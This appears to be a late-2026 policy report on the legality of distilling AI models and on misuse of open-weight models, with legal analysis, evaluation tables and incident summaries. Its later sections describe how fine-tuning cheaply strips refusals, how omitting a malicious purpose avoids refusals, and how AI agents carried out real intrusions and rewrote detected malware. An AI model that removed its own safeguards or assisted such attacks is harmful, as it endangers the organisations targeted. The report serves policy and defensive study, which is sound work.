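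Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that came with a database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while a copyright binds everyone. The appeals court in New York took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim as an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation, because the developer doesn't own the model's answers either.

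A California ruling also poses a problem for developers. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup rejected claims against a company that had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. Alsup objected that X wanted to exclude others from content it did not own, and that its terms left no room for fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But the ruling concerned terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, which Alsup distinguished from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. The posts were also public already, whereas a distiller pays for new answers from a model. The appeals court that covers San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has not clearly chosen between the two approaches.

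A judge might also refuse to enforce the ban because it restricts competition. Companies are largely free to choose their customers, but courts are more suspicious when a company will deal only with customers who promise not to compete. Even a developer that won might recover little in damages, since it would struggle to value the misuse of answers it doesn't claim to own.

Contracts also don't bind outsiders. If SenseTime bought saved exchanges from data vendors, as Anthropic alleges, it may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those exchanges. Anthropic could sue the reseller that accepted the terms, but the reseller may be a shell company with little money.

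A pending case may show how courts treat such restrictions. The legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi Technologies in November 2025 for allegedly training a commercial AI product on its database in breach of a licence. In December the judge denied Alexi's request for emergency relief because the harm it feared was too speculative, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. That order did not settle the main dispute. Fastcase's agreement with a single company is easier to enforce than terms that millions of people accept with a click.

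### Copyright

A copyright claim requires a valid copyright and the copying of protected expression. Developers would probably fail to show that they hold a valid copyright in their models' outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. It upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his AI system had made on its own.

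The court did not decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office considers a prompt alone usually not enough, but says people can own the parts they write themselves and the creative way they arrange the rest. The person who writes the prompts and arranges the output would normally be the customer, so if anyone owns part of the exchanges that Moonshot allegedly collected, it is more likely Moonshot than Anthropic.

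Even if developers owned their models' answers, they would still have trouble using copyright against distillation. Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and a student model mostly learns how to do a task. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, courts allowed companies to copy software to find out how it worked. Connectix used what it learned to sell a rival to Sony's PlayStation. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* argues that distillation fits this pattern, because the distiller studies what a model does and never sees its code or weights.

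OpenAI's accusation that people working for Moonshot extracted hidden reasoning might support a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. But a reasoning trace has no human author either. And according to Henderson and Lemley, the Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that the law doesn't cover getting round a model's guardrails. Patent law is no more promising. Developers hadn't accused distillers of infringing any patent, according to IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*.

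### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone acquired it by improper means, or used or disclosed it knowing it had been acquired that way.

A closed model's weights easily meet the definition of a trade secret, but a distiller obtains only the model's answers, which the developer sells to anyone who pays. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat something open to thousands of users as secret. The developer would have to argue that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken as a whole, which customers can use without ever receiving a copy. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, sets out this theory in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret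 Context* and says she found no published decision on it.

A trade secret claim over the hidden reasoning traces that Moonshot allegedly extracted would probably be stronger than one over ordinary answers. Developers hide these traces because competitors would find them useful, which is close to the legal definition of a trade secret.

The other question is whether the distiller used improper means. The Act expressly permits reverse engineering, such as buying a product and taking it apart to see how it works. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), courts have held that breaking a website's terms does not make reverse engineering improper. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that reverse engineering protects people who own a product, while a customer who rents access to a model has accepted conditions. Both arguments have some force, but the second depends on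 the terms being enforceable.

The best precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that collecting so many with a bot could still be improper. Anthropic can make a similar argument about the scale of Alibaba's alleged campaign.

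The comparison is imperfect. Compulife's quotes came from an existing secret database, parts of which the bot could reconstruct, while Claude generates each answer anew. Compulife had also built its website for people to use by hand, whereas Anthropic sells access for software as well as for people, so a large number of automated requests is less suspicious.

A closer case began on 26 February 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued its competitor Pathway for allegedly extracting secrets from its system. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) described it as an early test of whether such extraction is lawful reverse engineering. The alleged secret was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a model's behaviour. This would be easier to protect than a model's general abilities because it is a specific text that OpenEvidence kept from users.

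### Computer access and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits entering a computer system without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Companies once used it against customers who had only broken their terms, but the Supreme Court largely ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a police database in return for money. Although this broke the rules, it did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. Similarly, a customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers is misusing answers they were allowed to request.

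In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court applied the same reasoning to public web pages, finding that hiQ probably did not violate the Act by collecting LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view. The ruling offers limited help to distillers of Claude, because using Claude requires an account. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

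The Act is more useful against a company that returns after a developer has banned it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power Ventures violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. It is less clear whether giving a false name is enough to make access unauthorised when the developer has never banned the user. Stolen login details and access keys are the simplest case, because their owner never let the thief use them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that charges under the Act may fit the alleged conduct better than trade-secret charges. Henderson and Lemley think that merely coaxing a model into answering a question it should refuse is probably not hacking.

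Paying for access to a model with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers. Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying about something important over the internet or telephone. A distiller that paid in full might argue that the developer lost no money, but the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a fraud doesn't have to cause the victim a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers, or the computing time used to produce them, count as property.

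The accused developers' best defence is that resellers committed the fraud. A developer that bought access from a reseller could be convicted of the reseller's crimes only if prosecutors proved that it knew about them and took part. This defence would be harder for MiniMax to use if, as Anthropic claims, it secretly set up a reseller of its own.

### A paying customer and a company with false accounts

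The table shows how the law would probably apply to two hypothetical companies. The first, an American start-up, opens an account in its own name, buys a million answers and trains a competing model on them. The second is banned from the service, returns with thousands of false accounts and knowingly pays for some of them with stolen cards.

| Legal ground | Paying customer | Company with false accounts |
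|---|---|---|
| Contract | Breach, but copyright law may override the ban on training | Same defence for the training, but not for false identities or evading a ban |
| Copyright | Little risk | Little risk |
| Trade secrets | Good argument for lawful reverse engineering | Much weaker argument, because the Act lists misrepresentation as improper means |
| Computer access | Little risk after *Van Buren* | Serious risk, especially with stolen keys |
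| Fraud | Little risk without a lie | Serious risk, and near-certain liability for the stolen cards |

The company that used false accounts is in a much weaker legal position because most of the possible charges and claims against it don't depend on who owns the answers. Preemption wouldn't excuse using a stolen card, and a prosecutor could charge the company without proving that it trained a model. But the penalty might then reflect the value of the stolen access, which could be far less than the value of the abilities the company gained.

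Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended in May 2025 that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service, according to Just Security. Such a law would remove most of the difference between the two cases. It would also criminalise honest customers who break a clause that courts might not enforce today.

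### Why no case has reached court

As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued a Chinese one over distillation, and American prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with it. They have brought charges over other transfers of AI technology. In March they accused three people of conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That case may have been easier to bring than one over distillation, because one of the accused was a US citizen and a shipment of servers leaves physical evidence.

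Training is harder to prove, and Tishler points out that a defendant could say it used the answers only to check its own model. Elon Musk said something similar in 2026 when he testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, calling it standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI". In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff could normally demand the defendant's training records. But China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official permission.

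Published weights offer another source of evidence. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some "shadow" models on a teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, then used the results to calculate how likely a suspect model's score would be if it had been trained independently of the teacher. With a threshold meant to wrongly flag 2% of independently trained models, the test caught every distilled one. But the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the suspects 3 billion. In a real case, experts would have to train convincing shadow versions of a model as large as K3 without knowing what else its developer had trained it on.

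Jurisdiction is less of an obstacle. American trade-secret law can apply to conduct abroad if an act in the United States furthered the offence. Motorola used this provision against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, and an appeals court upheld that use in 2024. Requests sent to American servers might qualify, though a court would have to decide whether it matters that they passed through a reseller in Singapore.

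Damages would be hard to collect because Chinese courts enforce few American judgments. China also has no extradition treaty with the United States. A judgment could still hurt Alibaba, which has shareholders and business to protect in the United States, but Moonshot has less to lose there.

American developers also have reasons to avoid court. They collected much of their training data from websites whose terms forbade it. Henderson and Lemley note that if a developer sued over its terms, the court might rule such terms unenforceable, and that a win might help the websites enforce theirs against developers. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms.

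### Chinese unfair-competition law

A Chinese court's judgment would be much easier to enforce against a company in China than an American court's. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to use improper means, including fraud and evading technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The victim has to show that the conduct harmed its interests and disrupted competition, but doesn't need to own a copyright. On paper, this law fits the alleged use of false accounts better than most American law does.

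Chinese courts have also protected AI models. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against the maker of a photo app that had copied the structure and parameters of a model belonging to Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. But distillation trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its parameters, so the ruling may not cover it.

Anthropic would also have to explain how it lost business in China when it refuses to sell Claude there. It would be asking a Chinese court to accept allegations that the Chinese government has repeatedly called baseless, and to enforce regional restrictions that the commerce ministry considers unfair. An American developer seems unlikely to choose this route while relations between the two governments are so poor.

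### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking. Many people therefore had little sympathy when Anthropic published its accusations in February. Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". A few months later, he admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Judge Alsup, who had earlier ruled against X, had found that training on the books was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. According to AI Law Wiki, the settlement covers only claims up to 25 August 2025 and does not license future training.

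A paying customer who distils Claude learns from text without the supplier's consent, much as Anthropic did with books and websites. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in calling this fair use and then forbidding competitors to do it. Book authors have a better legal claim than Anthropic in one respect, because they own copyrights in their books, while Anthropic probably owns none in Claude's answers.

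Distillation looks worse when market harm is considered, because a distilled model can take customers directly from the model it learned from, whereas a chatbot and a novel are different products. According to Holland & Knight (2026), market harm and whether Meta obtained the works unlawfully are both central issues in the suit that five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow filed against Meta in May 2026. A company that used false accounts to build a competing model would do badly on both issues.

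Using false accounts and stolen cards is more like building a pirated library, as Anthropic did, than like training on purchased books. The remedies differ, however. Just Security argues that authors can hold American developers responsible in American courts, and Anthropic's payment shows that this can work. Anthropic has no comparably realistic way to make Moonshot pay. Anthropic's past conduct would not give Moonshot much of a legal defence either, because courts can refuse some remedies to a plaintiff who has behaved badly, but generally only when the misconduct is closely connected to the claim.

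### People who download the weights

A ruling against Moonshot would probably not make it illegal to use Kimi K3. People who downloaded the weights never agreed to Anthropic's terms and did not open false accounts. Anthropic is also unlikely to win a copyright claim against them, because it probably owns no copyright in the answers K3 was trained on.

Trade-secret law carries more risk, because it also applies to people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone else acquired it improperly. Tishler describes a start-up that builds a product on an open model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled a closed one. The law on such users developed around secrets passed between identifiable people and companies, and Tishler finds it unclear how it applies to weights that anyone can download. American officials have publicly accused Moonshot, so a large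 company could hardly claim not to have heard the allegation, but hearing an unproven accusation is not the same as knowing it is true.

Users would have a good defence even after a court ruling. Information stops being a trade secret once it is widely known, even if someone stole it first. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court refused to stop a man from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. Thousands of people may hold copies of K3's weights, but it is less clear that anyone knows the abilities inside them, since nobody can read those abilities out of 2.8 trillion numbers.

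Hosting companies face more legal risk than ordinary users. A large host that signs a commercial agreement with Moonshot deals directly with the accused company, so a court might order it to stop if it were helping Moonshot evade an injunction. Government sanctions could also affect hosts, even without a court ruling.

Users may face a more familiar risk from copyright claims by book authors. Researchers from Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, according to Beck Reed Riden. The models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, apparently because they had memorised them in pre-training. Someone who downloads such a model might therefore hold copies of other people's books. This risk is unrelated to distillation and also applies to American open-weight models.

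## What tests and incidents show about misuse of published weights

Hardly anyone can see what people do with downloaded weights, so most of the evidence about misuse comes from tests. Researchers have shown that users can cheaply remove a published model's refusals, and that the newest open-weight models can break into weakly defended computer networks on their own. British officials say that open-weight models have contributed to a rise in cyberattacks since September 2026. It is hard to tell how many of those attacks would have failed if the weights had not been published, because attackers use closed models too.

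### How cheaply users can remove safeguards

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used a single GPU and less than $200 to retrain Meta's Llama 2 models to stop refusing harmful requests. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, then refused about 1% of such requests on two benchmarks and kept its general abilities. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did the same to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one GPU, and to the 8-billion-parameter version in one minute.

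Closed models can have the same weakness if their developer lets customers fine-tune them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, which cost less than $0.20. But OpenAI can screen the training data customers upload, which Meta can't do for a downloaded copy of Llama.

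Kimi K3 is forty times the size of the largest Llama models in these experiments, so retraining it would take much more hardware, though it would still cost very little compared with the original training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A model that never refuses is dangerous only if it can do something harmful. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

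They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. In biology, it practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could search the web. In hacking, it practised capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, and did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI took these results as a reason to publish.

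The test measured what an attacker could make from the weights, but the result applies only to gpt-oss and the models available in 2025. An attacker doing the same training now would start from a much more capable model, such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI was also testing its own product, which it wanted to release. High scores on biology tests don't show that a person could produce a weapon with the model's help.

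### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how effectively they could filter dangerous biology out of training data. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, used a classifier to decide which of those to remove, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

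They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. Models with earlier defences, added after pre-training, withstood less than a tenth as much. To restore the knowledge, an attacker would therefore have to collect a great deal of specialised text and already know which texts mattered.

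The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt or connected them to a search tool that found it. This is a serious gap because AI agents routinely search the web. The experiment used only small models. An attacker could also train a filtered model on a closed model's harmless answers, which Kaunismaa and colleagues found can restore some dangerous ability.

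Moonshot made a similar attempt with K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking data from the training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro was nevertheless better at hacking than any other open-weight model the British government had tested. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much better it would have been without the filtering, but general programming skill evidently carries over to hacking.

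### Safeguards that resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to make refusals harder to remove after training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined several defences that had seemed to work in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack, even a different random seed, could defeat them. Because an attacker can keep trying variations until one works, developers have to anticipate all of them.

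In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most effective settings for each attack on each model. A defence called Triplet did better than the others. The comparison helps developers choose between defences, but even Triplet may be too weak to rely on against a determined attacker.

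### Hacking tests of the newest models

Governments have tested the hacking ability of recent open-weight models more thoroughly than anything else. The table compares the main results with those of a strong closed model on the same test. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws. "The Last Ones" and "Doing Life" are simulated company networks.

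| Open-weight model | Test and tester | Result | Closed model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, CAISI | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive, CAISI | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, UK AISI / CAISI | 1 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 (best closed model) |
| GLM-5.3 | CyberGym, Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
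| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Doing Life, UK AISI | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 (Mythos 5) |

The GLM-5.2 figures come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, which suggest that the model is as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Moonshot later did the opposite with K3.1 Pro.

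The Last Ones is a simulated network of about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 completed it once, so UK AISI / CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the network had no active defenders and the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms.

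The most important result came on 8 December, when AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. One of these, Doing Life, had antivirus software on every machine, and its designers had switched off weaker ways of logging in (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). K3.1 Pro broke through Doing Life in three of ten attempts and through a harder version once. Mythos 5 broke through the original version twice and came close on the harder one (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

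Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. K3.1 Pro's true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from about 3% to 56%, so one could be considerably better, though the similar results on all three networks make a very large difference less likely. Both models failed on the hardest network, Zero Energy, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed. K3.1 Pro therefore did not extend the "absolute frontier", as Moonshot had promised, but it did extend the open-weight one.

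UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, but warned in July that this did not show whether they would repeat the large jump in ability that closed models made in spring 2026. K3.1 Pro has now reached the level of Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations because it considered the model's abilities too dangerous for general sale, and about five months later K3.1 Pro made them available to anyone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

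Attacks with these models are also cheap. A successful K3.1 Pro attack cost about $42. Even if each failed attempt cost as much, an attacker with a success rate of three in ten would spend an average of $140 per success. In UK AISI's July tests, tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time cost an average of $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. Low costs matter because an attacker can run the same attack against thousands of organisations and needs only a few to be badly defended.

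### Refusals

K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of UK AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers didn't have to jailbreak or alter it. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code, but it complied after a few more tries.

GLM-5.2 behaved less consistently. CAISI gave it 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI set it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which ask for a working attack without saying that anyone will misuse it, GLM-5.2 never refused. An attacker could therefore avoid a refusal by leaving out the reason for a request.

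That probably explains why the same model did worse in another test. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it. The contrast suggests that Opus has effective safeguards, but also that a legitimate security researcher would find it much less useful.

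CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it had tested, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could count as a safeguard failure even though it would not help anyone make a weapon.

None of these tests altered the models' weights to remove refusals, so they show only how much help a person could get by asking. Removing refusals would make little difference for models that already refuse almost nothing, such as K3.1 Pro with hacking requests.

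### Reported attacks with open-weight models

Attackers have started using these abilities against real organisations. NCSC officials said on 24 November that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers use agentic offensive frameworks, programs originally meant for security testing. A framework gives an AI model hacking tools and instructions and tracks its progress as it searches a target's systems for weaknesses. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers took control of others' systems.

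The NCSC said attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", but did not say how many attacks used each. Since resellers mostly offer closed models, the statement is good evidence that open-weight models contribute to the attacks, but not that most of the attacks use them.

The most widely discussed framework is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to break into the European Commission's systems in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The frameworks also create enough network noise for defenders to detect them easily, though future versions may be stealthier.

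The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that even older open-weight models such as DeepSeek's can be powerful with a good framework, because "the safeguards are easy to overcome". In one attack, the hackers told an agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's website handled database queries. Johnson does not identify the model.

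Loui's description is partial evidence against the idea that each stronger open-weight release brings a new wave of attacks. If older models can already break into badly defended organisations, withholding the newest weights would not protect those organisations. The strongest models make more difference against targets that have fixed the obvious weaknesses.

The timing of the increase in attacks also leaves it unclear whether published weights contributed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not yet risen noticeably in late September, even though software makers were issuing fixes at record rates. The increase became clear only later in the autumn, after Moonshot had published K3's weights in July and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. But better attack frameworks, which attackers could also connect to closed models, would have had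 the same effect.

Almost all publicly reported attacks using open-weight models have involved hacking. No public report appears to describe a biological attack prepared with one. The evidence about biology comes from tests, which are a much weaker guide to real harm because an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

### Misuse of closed models

Closed models have also contributed to serious attacks, and the evidence is far more detailed than it is for open-weight models. Anthropic's September report covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and makers of commercial spyware.

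A group linked to Russian espionage used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote and redeployed it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

Anthropic also described criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took about 200 customers' data. In one operation of about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. The criminals also stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

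These cases show that attackers can do a great deal of damage with AI without open weights. They also show that a closed developer can intervene. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and passed information to the authorities where appropriate. If the Russian group had run Kimi on its own machines, no developer could have closed its account, and probably nobody could have described its work in such detail. But the disruption may not have lasted, because a banned group can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

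Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards. The attackers in its report used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This makes the December result for K3.1 Pro more worrying, because K3.1 Pro may now be a better hacking tool than any Claude model that attackers can readily misuse. That inference depends on Mythos remaining limited to vetted users, on Fable's safeguards holding up against constant testing by resellers and jailbreakers, and on other closed developers protecting their models equally well.

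### Why the records are incomplete

Anthropic can read the requests customers send to Claude, so it can see what an attacker was trying to do and which steps the model carried out. But it doesn't detect every attacker, and it chose the published cases because they were especially notable or new, so they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic also benefits from appearing to control misuse well.

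When attackers use downloaded weights, usually only they see the requests sent to the model. The victim sees network traffic and malicious files, which often look much the same whichever model produced them. Investigators can sometimes identify the model because attackers are careless. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) mentions exposed servers and prompts left behind in malicious software. In the JadePuffer ransomware attack, the AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds but apparently invented the bitcoin address for the payment. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are probably more dangerous, and investigators learn less about them.

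Counting known cases could therefore badly underestimate the misuse of open weights. Suppose Anthropic notices half of the attacks that use Claude, while investigators identify the model in only one in twenty attacks that use downloaded weights. Ten known cases of each would represent 20 attacks with Claude and 200 with open weights. Nobody knows the detection rates, so known cases don't show which kind of model attackers use more.

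The companies that host models as large as K3 could fill part of this gap by looking for misuse and publishing what they find, as Anthropic does. A capable criminal group or a government could avoid this monitoring by renting or buying its own chips, but many of the attackers the NCSC describes want something cheap and easy. Checking customers and monitoring hacking requests, as the Little Tech Association proposes for the largest models, would make such attacks harder and produce better evidence.

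### Evidence that would change the balance

The case against publishing weights would become much stronger if investigators traced a serious attack to an open-weight model and found that the attackers had first tried closed models and failed. That would show the weights had made a difference. A successful attack on a well-defended network would also strengthen the case. UK AISI's new test networks have better security than its old ones but still no human defenders, so its tests can't show how K3.1 Pro would do against people trying to stop it.

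For biology, a controlled trial would be more informative than another set of questions. Researchers could give people with little training a harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those for a dangerous one. Some would use an open-weight model without refusals, and others would use closed models and websites that anyone can use. If the first group did no better, the weights would probably add little for people of that skill level, though experts might still benefit.

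The case against publication could weaken if most of the attacks since September were found to have used resold access to closed models, because governments would then achieve more by pursuing resellers than by restricting weights. Evidence that defenders had used open-weight models to repair flaws on a large scale would also support publication. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations secure older software that receives little attention, but nobody appears to have measured whether those repairs outnumber the attacks.

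Developers could also find out whether filtering works in a near-frontier model. Moonshot could let UK AISI compare K3.1 Pro with a version trained on the hacking data that Moonshot filtered out. If the filtered version were much weaker at hacking and nearly as good at programming, other developers would have a practical way to publish safer weights. If the two were equally good at hacking, developers would have to choose between withholding a strong programming model and publishing one that is also a strong hacking tool.

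## Risks to users of Chinese models and the bans on official use

Chinese models may also put their users at risk. Officials worry that the models could expose data to the Chinese government, repeat its propaganda, write insecure code, follow an attacker's instructions or contain hidden behaviour.

Different concerns apply depending on how someone uses the model. DeepSeek's app and website send every request to DeepSeek. Someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on their own machine need not send data to anyone, because weights cannot connect to the internet by themselves. Customers of an American hosting company send their requests to that company.

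| Concern | Chinese company's online service | Weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The company receives every request | The company receives nothing by default |
| Political censorship | From training and from the company's filters | From training only |
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile instructions | Yes, though the company can add protection | Yes, and the user has to add protection |
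| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and the company can change the model at any time | Possible, but the file stays the same and anyone can test it |

### Data access

DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored users' data in China, where the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries, including users' chats. That April, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company owned by ByteDance without their consent. Neither case shows that the Chinese government read the data, but users could not have prevented it from doing so.

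Running the weights locally largely removes this risk. An AI agent with internet access could still send files out, for example if an attacker tricked it, but its owner can restrict or cut off that access.

### Political censorship

In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1's were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

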